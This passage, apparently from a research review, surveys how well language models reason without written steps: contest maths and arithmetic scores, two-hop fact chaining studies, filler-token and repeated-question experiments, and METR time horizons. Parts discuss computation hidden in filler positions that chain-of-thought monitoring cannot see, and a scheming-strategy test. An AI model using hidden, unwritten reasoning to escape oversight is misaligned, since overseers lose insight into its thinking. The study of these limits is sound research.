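Some of the answers in the contest set are wrong. Opus 4.5 extracted the problems and answers from PDF files with, in Greenblatt's words, "no serious validation or checks", and he thinks probably fewer than 98% of the recorded answers are correct. When a recorded answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem is usually marked wrong. If 2% of the answers are wrong, this lowers the score of a model that solves 45% of the problems by about one percentage point, and the score of a model that solves 20% by less than half a point.

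There is also a rough upper limit on the number of errors. When it could reason at length, Opus 4.5 matched the recorded answer on 90.6% of all the problems and on 97.6% of those rated 3 or lower. Unless the model and the answer key often made the same mistake, the key can't be wrong on more than about 9% of the problems, and it must be right on nearly all the easy ones. Even 9% would lower Opus 4.5's immediate score by only about four or five points, far too little to affect the comparison with GPT-5.1. (Wrong answers matter more for a model like Astra, which gets most of the set right.)

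Contamination is harder to quantify. Greenblatt thinks some of the problems probably appear in training data in the same document as their answers, but that this needn't matter much if those documents don't recur too often. Newer models have generally trained on more text, so they could have seen more of these documents, which could explain some of their improvement.

Memorisation can't be the main cause of the whole pattern. The best models improved just as much on the random arithmetic, where there was nothing to memorise. And if contest answers had been accumulating on the web, GPT-5.1 should have benefited too, yet it did barely better than GPT-4o. Answers could still have leaked into one developer's training data. Greenblatt reports the check of accuracy against difficulty only for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so the scores of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 are more open to doubt. Both did far better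 on the contest problems than their arithmetic would suggest. They may have been trained more on contest mathematics, but partly memorised answers would produce the same result.

### How much of the rise is better arithmetic

Greenblatt describes many of the MATHCOUNTS problems as requiring some basic algebra followed by arithmetic. A model could therefore improve on them by calculating better, without getting better at working out what to calculate. This would fit a 2024 finding by Sprague and colleagues that models without written steps had more trouble carrying out a plan than making one.

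Across the 17 models that took both tests, the correlation between contest and arithmetic scores is about 0.94, where 1 would mean that the contest score rose in a straight line with the arithmetic score. But newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation would probably be high even if the two skills had little to do with each other.

Comparisons between individual models are more informative, and they suggest that contest performance depends on more than arithmetic. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 all scored about 16% on arithmetic, but their contest scores range from 20% to 32%. Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.1 on arithmetic but better on the contest problems. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the arithmetic score rose by less than 3 points while the contest score rose by 8. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the arithmetic score rose more than the contest score.

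Some of the problems that Opus 4.5 gets wrong don't involve much calculation either. One is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. A palindrome with the digits *a*, *b*, *a* is a multiple of 11 when 2*a* − *b* is 0 or 11, which gives 121, 242, 363, 484, 616, 737, 858 and 979, so the answer is 8. The difficulty lies in finding the rule and keeping count. Opus 4.5 did correctly count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, a product that appears in many textbook problems about pairing things off.

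Better arithmetic could still account for more of the rise than these comparisons suggest, because the generated expressions test calculations that contest problems rarely require, such as dividing −805 by 30 and rounding down. Contest problems are full of small positive numbers, fractions and square roots. Opus 4.5 could be much better than Opus 4 at contest arithmetic but only slightly better at the generated expressions. Testing this would require contest problems sorted by how much calculation they involve, or pairs of problems with the same structure and easier or harder numbers.

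## Chaining facts without writing them down

When a model gets a contest problem wrong, it is hard to tell whether it misread the problem, miscalculated or had too few layers to finish the computation. Errors on questions that chain ordinary facts are easier to interpret, because testers can also ask about each fact separately. For example, if a model can name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his wife, but can't immediately name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it must have failed to connect the two facts.

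### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap, which measures how often a model gets a combined question wrong despite answering each of its single-hop questions correctly. They asked GPT-3 models of different sizes two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. Larger models knew more individual facts, but their accuracy on the combined questions rose more slowly, so the gap did not shrink.

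The size of the gap depends on which questions it is measured over. Suppose a model knows both facts for 50 out of 100 questions and answers 20 of those 50 correctly. The gap is 30% of all the questions, but 60% of the questions for which the model knows both facts. If a larger model knows both facts for 80 questions and answers 32 of them correctly, the second figure stays at 60%, but the first rises to 48% even though the larger model is no worse at connecting facts.

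*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) confirmed that the gap persists in newer models, using tasks such as going from a park to the capital of its country, or from a book to its author's year of birth. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) compared frontier models with and without written steps on two-hop questions about real people and things. Balesni, Korbak and Evans thought the difference might be narrowing as models grew, but they couldn't rule out that the larger models had memorised more of the answers.

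### Which lookup fails

Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two lookups failed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined the internal vectors of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For example, the model had to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is called the bridge entity because he links the two facts.

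The researchers tested the first hop by replacing "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and comparing the model's vectors at the end of the phrase about the singer. If the model had worked out who sang "Superstition", its vector should have pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder with the original song than with the replacement. This would happen half the time by chance. At the layer with the strongest effect, it happened 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. When the researchers changed the relation instead of the song ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"), the figures were 63% for the smallest model and 76% for the largest.

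To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the vector to point more strongly to Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for the simple prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened 64% of the time in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity, but no better at using it for the next lookup. They suggest that this could be why the compositionality gap didn't shrink as GPT-3 models got larger.

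These percentages count how often a change had an effect in the right direction, however small, so they are not accuracy scores. The method also follows only one route through the network, one layer at a time, so it could miss other ways of connecting the facts. The percentages are averages, and results varied widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the types, there was evidence of both hops in more than 80% of prompts, while for others there was almost none.

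*Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers and found that they identify the bridge entity in the early layers, which should leave plenty of layers for the second lookup. Yet according to Balesni and colleagues' summary of the results, later layers often don't use the bridge entity even when the model has found it.

The layer where a model stores each fact could explain this. If it looks up Lennon's wife in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon as the performer until layer 20, it has already passed the layer it needs. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the wrong order, so this alone would still leave accuracy at around 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts in more than one layer.

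### Correct answers without the intermediate step

A model can also get a two-hop question right without making both hops. It could memorise a link between the two ends of the chain. Many texts about "Imagine" mention Yoko Ono, so a model could learn to associate her with the song and the word "spouse" without identifying John Lennon. A model could also guess, since "English" will often be right when a question asks for the official language of a novelist's home country.

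In a follow-up to the work on Llama 2, researchers tried to exclude questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training texts, as well as questions that models could answer by guessing or from part of the question. On the remaining questions, the best models connected the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The models did much better when they wrote out the steps.

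The same model can use both chaining and shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found some pathways that make both hops and others that skip the intermediate fact. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found two mechanisms in the models they studied, one of which computes the intermediate fact on the way to the answer. A correct answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence of chaining, even when the model knows both facts.

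### Chaining invented facts

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by training a model on invented facts, which nobody has written about before. Balesni and colleagues further trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

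There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to connect such facts. The other 243 were for testing. All four models learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the correct city about the same probability as a random one from the test set.

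The researchers then tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. They trained Llama 3 8B on the first fact of each chain using only its early layers, and on the second fact using only later ones. It still couldn't connect them. Rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity internally didn't help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

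Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of chaining, because if Russ and Showing always appear together, the model can learn to associate them directly, as with "Imagine" and Yoko Ono.

The clearest positive result came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It then had to answer questions such as when Nadia's favourite language was released, which required a fact about Scala from its earlier training. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, it got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones and roughly 20% of the questions that required both. It therefore correctly answered about three in ten of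 the questions for which it had both facts. No text links Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Scala's release date, so the model must have combined the two facts.

It is still unclear why this worked when two invented facts did not. Balesni and colleagues left the question open, but they guess that a model may represent an entity differently as the answer to one lookup and as the starting point of another. For example, a model may be able to answer "Who is Russ married to?" with Hay but not use that answer to look up where Hay was born. Scala could be easier to use because it appears in many contexts in the model's training data, both as an answer and as a subject.

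Facts from a model's original training appear in far more varied contexts than facts in a small fine-tuning dataset. The complete failure to chain two invented facts would therefore be a misleading guide to what models can do with facts from their original training.

### Real facts in unlikely combinations

Greenblatt's January 2026 dataset combines real facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written about. Most chains start with a number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's seats in the House of Representatives. The next hop uses this number to find an element, an award winner or the US state that joined the union in that position. Further hops may lead to the state's motto or flower, or the winner's date of birth.

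One three-hop question adds 1900 to the atomic number of gold and asks for the birth year of the Best Actress winner for a film released in that year. Gold is element 79, Sally Field won for a film released in 1979, and she was born in 1946. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. Few texts are likely to connect gold with Sally Field's year of birth.

To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose kinds of question with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%. He did the same for the intermediate answers. He also avoided descriptions that are used almost like names. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to refer to Andrew Johnson that a model may barely need a separate step to identify him, which would make a two-hop question closer to a single hop. These precautions seem to have worked, because Haiku 3.5, a small model that should be as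 good as any at guessing common answers, scored low on the two-hop questions.

The table shows accuracy results from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The filler is a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

| Model | Filler | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not stated | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4 | none | 17% | 5% |
| Opus 4 | count to 300 | 31% | 7% |
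| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | count to 300 | 60% | 34% |

For a comparison of a wider range of models, Greenblatt reported each model's best result from filler, five repeats of the question or neither. GPT-4's scores probably come from this comparison, so they are best compared with the other two models' filler scores. Whichever scores are used, two-hop accuracy rose a lot between GPT-4 in 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Only Gemini 3 Pro shows a clear rise in three-hop accuracy, since GPT-4's 3.9% and even Opus 4's 7% are not far from what guessing could achieve. Gemini's scores also depend on the workaround Greenblatt used to keep it from reasoning.

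This is consistent with the earlier finding that size didn't help. Press, Yang and their colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family, up to 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 70 billion for Llama 2. Greenblatt compared models released years apart, which also differ in training data and methods.

All the models he tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions. This is a sharper drop than the other scores would suggest. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% and 34% are about what we'd expect if it made each connection between two facts successfully 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Four hops require three connections, which would give about 22%. Gemini may have run out of layers. But the four-hop questions also tend to involve obscure facts, such as how many counties a state has or on what day of the month an actor was born, so the connections themselves may have been harder.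 (GPT-6 Astra has since answered some longer chains correctly.)

How obscure the facts are affects the scores. On a version with facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy with filler rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt suggests, with little confidence, that this is because the new version left out award winners, whom Gemini may recall unusually well.

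It is hard to predict which of several similar questions a model will get right. Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave the motto of the 34th state to join the union (Kansas) when the question described 34 only as the atomic number of selenium. It failed to give the flower of the 28th state (Texas) when the question described 28 as the atomic number of nickel. Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in ten correct and ten incorrect three-hop answers.

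Opus 4 also did better than Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 is newer and beat it on contest problems and arithmetic, so progress on immediate answers to mathematics problems doesn't always carry over to chains of facts. A reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much and may be a smaller model. If so, chaining facts may depend more on size than mathematics does, where better training can make up for a smaller size, but this is speculation.

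### Recalling facts in parallel

Greenblatt compared chaining with lookups that a model can do in parallel by asking models to add the answers to several simple questions, such as how old Rosalind Franklin was when she died and how many crusades there were to the Holy Land.

Models did much better on these questions. With two facts to add, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler and 86.7% without it, so filler made much less difference here than it did for chains.

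Greenblatt then asked the models to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, instead of giving the sum itself. Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36.0%. Both sets of questions add the same kinds of facts, except that the harder set leaves out atomic numbers. Opus 4.5 almost never gets a lookup wrong on its own, so most of its drop probably comes from having to do the lookup after the addition.

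Models also become less accurate when they have to sum more facts. Greenblatt tested sums of up to ten facts and found that models were "a decent amount better" at adding a given number of facts than at chaining the same number, though he had expected a larger difference. Many of the wrong sums were close. With six facts, Gemini 3 Pro was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, when the median total was 288. Its totals tended to be too low, possibly because it sometimes left out one of the numbers.

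Getting close to the right number helps much less when the next step depends on it. If a model is off by one when working out which state to look up, it will look up the wrong state and almost always give the wrong motto or flower.

### Looking facts up in the prompt

Chains are also much easier when the model doesn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

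With tables, the model can find each answer by matching text, so it needs no knowledge of the facts. But it still has to make the hops in order, because it can't find the right row in the second table until it has the result from the first. Opus 4.5 evidently has enough layers for four such steps, at least some of the time, so four hops alone are unlikely to be too many for the network. Recalling a fact probably takes more layers than finding it in a table, or the model may have trouble using one recalled fact to recall another.

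Balesni and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Llama 3 8B could connect invented facts when both were in the prompt. The attention steps can draw on both facts directly, without retrieving either from the model's memory. A limit of two or three hops therefore applies to recalled facts and may not apply to tasks where the relevant information is already in the prompt.

### Leo Gao's prediction

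In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He opened a market on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, titled *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought by 2026?* The model had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gao asked people not to post the answer, so that it wouldn't end up in training data.

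The rules allowed any model that was recognisably a transformer, as long as its developers hadn't trained it on questions that combine unrelated facts. The prompt couldn't contain examples of such questions either. The model had to answer correctly at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token.

An early attempt showed that a single question was not enough. A user reported that Google's Gemini chatbot had answered correctly, and that it also did so when the question involved gold and Einstein. After about three tries, Gao found a similar pair of facts for which Gemini's answer was far off. He argued that such failures should be hard to find if a model could combine simple facts.

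By the end of 2025, models could reliably answer the original question. Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts, with no examples or repeats in the prompt. Greenblatt sampled at temperature 1, where the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the model must have given the correct answer a very high probability. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also got it right every time, but only with ten examples or five repeats of the question.

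Gao's harder question was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it. These runs used twenty examples to stop Gemini from reasoning, which the rules probably didn't allow. Greenblatt later stopped it from reasoning on this question with a longer prefill instead. His usual prompt consistently made Gemini reason at temperature 0, but at 0.3, after he discarded the replies that contained reasoning, the remaining eight were all correct.

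Greenblatt, who had bet play money on yes in the first market, concluded that Gao had been wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes. He has a good case on the questions as worded, especially the first. But Gao had explained in the comments that he wanted accuracy close to 99% on similar simple questions, about as high as the accuracy on the facts and on the arithmetic would allow. He would accept 96%, but 70% would mean that "something is wrong".

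On Greenblatt's set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when given no examples and asked the question once. Repeating the question five times, which the rules don't seem to forbid, raised this to 84.7%. That is far better than Gao expected, but well short of the accuracy he asked for.

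## Meaningless extra tokens before the answer

Opus 4.5 scored 20 points higher on sums like Gao's when the prompt repeated the question five times. Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, also help some recent models. The answers still count as immediate, because the tester supplies the extra text and the model writes nothing before answering.

### How extra positions could help

A model runs every token of the prompt, including meaningless ones, through all its layers. If ten dots follow the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", attention at each dot can draw on the whole question. The model could retrieve 74 for tungsten at one dot and 6 for carbon at another. In a higher layer, it could then use attention to bring both numbers to the position that produces the answer, and add them there.

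Without the dots, the model has to do most of this at the end of the question and at the answer, because positions earlier in the question can't use what comes later. By the same reasoning, filler placed before the question shouldn't help, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that it gave no benefit. Repeating the question may have an extra advantage over filler, since the model can use the whole question when it processes each word of the second copy.

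Filler doesn't add layers, however. If the model retrieves a number at one dot in layer 20, later positions can use it only from layer 21 upwards. The number can't go back to the bottom of the stack, because the next token is another dot whatever the model has computed. The post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making the layers wider, and a chain of thought to adding more of them. (By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, the longer text does add a very small amount of depth.)

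Doing more work in parallel at each layer can still help with a chain of steps. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step takes 20, so it can do three steps. If spreading the work over many positions cuts this to 15 layers per step, the model can do four. A gain on a problem with many steps is therefore not evidence that the model has exceeded the limit set by its number of layers.

### Which models benefit

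Early tests of filler mostly found no benefit. A row of dots didn't help the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, and in 2023 other researchers found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4, however, gained about 10 points on GSM8K with filler, though it showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks. For the models that didn't improve, it wasn't clear whether their design prevented them from using filler or they hadn't learned to use it.

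Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use meaningless extra tokens, in this case dots. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each column of digits is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while an attention step compares items only in pairs. The model can add one pair at each dot, then check in the next layer whether a third item cancels the sum, and it can do this for all the dots in parallel.

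The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only because its training data also included worked solutions that listed the sums of the pairs, which it could compute in parallel. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, didn't teach it to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from them, but didn't rule out that larger ones might.

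Greenblatt's tests in December 2025 showed that several models had already learned to use extra tokens without any special training, as far as anyone knows. These are some of the scores on his contest problems from *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*:

| Model | Released | Problem stated once | Five copies | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
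| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Opus 3 | March 2024 | 19.2% | 21.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 20.9% | 26.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
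| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |

Among the models he tested, Greenblatt names Opus 3 as the first to benefit measurably. The evidence for Opus 3 is weak, since a gain that large would occur by chance between one and two times in a hundred, and he tested 21 models. GPT-4.1 had an equally convincing gain from repeats on the contest problems but did slightly worse with them on arithmetic. The evidence is much stronger for Sonnet 3.5, released three months after Opus 3, because a gain as large as its own would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

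The jump between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is harder to explain. Giving the models ten copies of the problem lowered GPT-5.1's arithmetic score from 15.7% to 13.5% but raised GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 33.3%. Filler, in the form of counting to 100, had almost no effect on either model's score. Among the weaker models that benefit at all, repeats usually help more than filler. For the strongest Anthropic models, repeats and filler help about equally.

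A single extra copy provides most of the gain. On the generated arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy, 55.1% with two, 58.5% with three and 60.4% with ten, and further copies added nothing. Very long filler can lower scores. GPT-4.1's arithmetic score fell from 15.8% to 11.0% when the filler was a count to 1,000.

A reader suggested that filler might help only because the prompt describes it as "extra space to process the problem", which could make the model expect to get the answer right. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. The model scored 45.8% when he mentioned filler in the prompt but left it out, and 45.2% when he didn't mention it at all. It scored 50.4% when he included the filler without explaining it, and 51.1% when he called the numbers "distractor tokens", the same as with his usual wording. Dots and the dummy Latin text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as counting.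 For this model, the presence of the tokens matters, and their content and description make little difference.

### Converting the gain into time

Opus 4.5 gained 6 points from repeats and Sonnet 3.5 gained 5, but Sonnet started from less than half of Opus's score, and the two models were probably gaining on different problems. To compare them, Greenblatt converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to solve problems that it gets right half the time. He then measured the gains in doublings, assuming that going from one minute to two is about as much progress as going from two to four.

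On this scale, repeats don't help weak models. Above a fairly sharp threshold of ability, they add roughly 0.4 doublings to the time horizon whatever the model's score. That is a factor of about 1.3, which would lengthen a three-minute horizon to about four minutes. The benefit from filler grows more gradually with ability and levels off at the same value. If the time horizon doubles about once a year, as Ward and colleagues estimate, 0.4 doublings equals about five months of progress.

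The figure is rough because the solving times are Opus 4.5's estimates and the set has too few very easy problems for Greenblatt to include the three weakest models.

### Larger gains and odd losses in 2026

GPT-6 Astra gained more from filler than Opus 4.5 had. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports quick tests in which the prompt included a count up to various numbers after the question. The table shows the change in percentage points on the competition problems, on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and on a numerical-answer test of strategic reasoning about scheming.

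| Filler | Competition problems | GPQA Diamond | Numeric strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 77.1% | 89.4% | 92.5% |
| Count to 10 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −14.2 |
| Count to 50 | +6.5 | +1.1 | −12.3 |
| Count to 100 | +9.5 | +3.7 | −10.4 |
| Count to 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
| Count to 1,000 | +11.6 | +2.7 | −7.5 |

With a count to 500 as filler, Astra scored about 89.5% on the competition problems. Filler eliminated more than half of its errors, compared with only about a tenth for Opus 4.5. Astra's score is close to the 90.6% that Opus 4.5 got on what seems to be nearly the same set when it could reason at length. Some of the recorded answers are wrong, so scores may not be able to go much higher.

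The loss on the strategy test was largest with a count to only 10 and mostly shrank as the filler got longer, which is strange because filler that gets in the way should do more harm when there is more of it. The testers also added a sentence about the filler to Astra's instructions, and that sentence could have lowered the score. With only 106 questions on the test, the small loss with a count to 500 could be chance, but the losses with counts to 10, 50 and 100 are probably real.

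*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested whether a count to 100 before the answer helped 13 recent models. On arithmetic like Greenblatt's, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, nearly matching his result of 46.8% to 58.7%. On multiplying two four-digit numbers, it rose from 71.8% to 81.8%. Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't prefill its replies and warn that this may have skewed the result. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but didn't improve on arithmetic.

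For some models, the kind of filler also matters a lot. When the prompt included ten examples, counting didn't help Qwen3 235B with multiplication, but other kinds of filler did. The kinds that helped most when the prompt included examples did the most harm when it didn't, and vice versa. This is hard to explain if filler only gives the model more room to compute.

In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3's filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so the model couldn't use them to work on the question. The filler still helped on multiplication problems given without examples. The researchers suggest that it may have changed how attention was distributed or where the answer fell in the text. So a gain from filler doesn't always come from extra reasoning. Greenblatt's control rules out the prompt's wording as the cause of Opus 4.5's gain, but it doesn't rule out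 this kind of effect.

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks by up to 12.4 points, and small open models gained more than larger ones. Greenblatt found the opposite pattern, but his problems need much more calculation and are harder to guess correctly, so filler may help in a different way on the two kinds of problem.

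### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues studied the internals of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems with known intermediate values. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% when it had to add a given number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death. When it had to add two recalled facts, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, while Kimi K2's rose from 27% to 36%. The largest gain was on small systems of equations, where DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61%. Filler had barely helped DeepSeek V3 in Greenblatt's tests, so a finding of no gain on one task doesn't show that filler won't help on another.

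The researchers used the logit lens to see what the models had computed at each position. This method converts a vector from a middle layer into token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. When a question asked for the sum of two numerical facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

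Filler also reduced the attention that the answer position in DeepSeek V3 paid directly to the question, from as much as 15.8% to 3–4% in the same layer. The answer position then attended to the filler, which in turn attended to the question.

Even if a number is readable at the filler positions, the model may not use it. Brauer and colleagues tested this by running pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, then copying the stored results at the filler positions from one run into the other. The answer to the question the copied results came from typically rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. With sums of two facts, replacing the results at only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of replacing them all, while replacing those at the other 41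 had little effect. DeepSeek V3 was therefore using the filler to work on the question, unlike Qwen3 in the multiplication experiment.

The equations show how this fits with the limit on depth. One problem sets the variable *ab* to 51 and the variable *da* to 2*ab* − 21, then asks for 3*da* − 79. The model has to calculate 102, 81 and 243 to reach 164. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 calculated such values at the answer position, with later values in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values were spread over the dots but still appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the position where it was written. Filler thus looked like a single pass spread over more positions, though Brauer and colleagues based this comparison on averages for one task.

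They also showed that another language model could read much of this hidden work. Given only the most prominent tokens from the filler positions, it named the intermediate values in 82–94% of the problems the original model had solved. These were easy cases, because each value was a number or a name. The method would miss computation that doesn't correspond to any word.

### Which baseline a trend should use

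The contest score rises by 28.6 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 if the prompt states each problem once, and by 34.7 points if it repeats the problem five times. Almost all the difference comes from Opus 4.5, since repeats don't change GPT-4's score. A trend that uses repeats or filler will look steeper than one that doesn't.

A long trend should use the plain condition, with the question stated once and no filler. This is the only condition available for most models back to GPT-3, and it means the same thing for all of them. The best kind and amount of filler varies by model and task, so a trend built on each model's best result would partly reflect how hard the testers searched for good filler. That trend would also include gains like Qwen3's on multiplication, which can't come from reasoning about the question.

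The plain condition underestimates what recent models can do without written reasoning. The error is about 0.4 doublings for Greenblatt's models and may be larger for Astra. An error of 0.4 doublings is small compared with several years of progress, but it matters when comparing two models released a few months apart.

A model's best score with filler, shown separately from the trend, is the better measure of what it could work out unseen. The model may not need a tester to supply the filler. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, to produce the meaningless tokens itself, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

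## Time horizons across 43 benchmarks

Accuracy on a single test is a poor way to measure progress from GPT-2 to the models of 2026. Without written reasoning, the best scores on GSM8K roughly tripled between 2022 and 2024, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, solves 84% of the newer problems that Zhang and colleagues collected in the same style, so later models can gain at most 16 percentage points. GPT-5.5 solves only 1% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, so that test can hardly distinguish it from older models.

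Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that this leaves no meaningful way to compare GPT-2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They add that benchmark builders often pick questions that current models get wrong. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, were filtered against the best models of the day. This makes models look worse relative to humans than a fair sample would.

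### Measuring difficulty in human time

Kwa and West work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their team measured each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each model by the length of task it completes half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. Among their tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a script to convert some data files takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. Because any test's tasks can be timed this way, researchers can pool many tests on one scale and add harder ones when models score near the maximum on the old ones.

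METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a prediction, and the prediction comes from a curve. If *t* is the human solving time of a task, the model's chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 whatever *k* is, so the chance is one half. Researchers know *t* for each task and whether the model succeeded, and they choose the *h* and *k* that fit those results best.

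Take a model with a horizon of 4 minutes. The table gives its chance of success for two values of *k*.

| Human solving time | Success if *k* = 1 | Success if *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 94% | 80% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 67% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 33% |
| 64 minutes | 6% | 20% |

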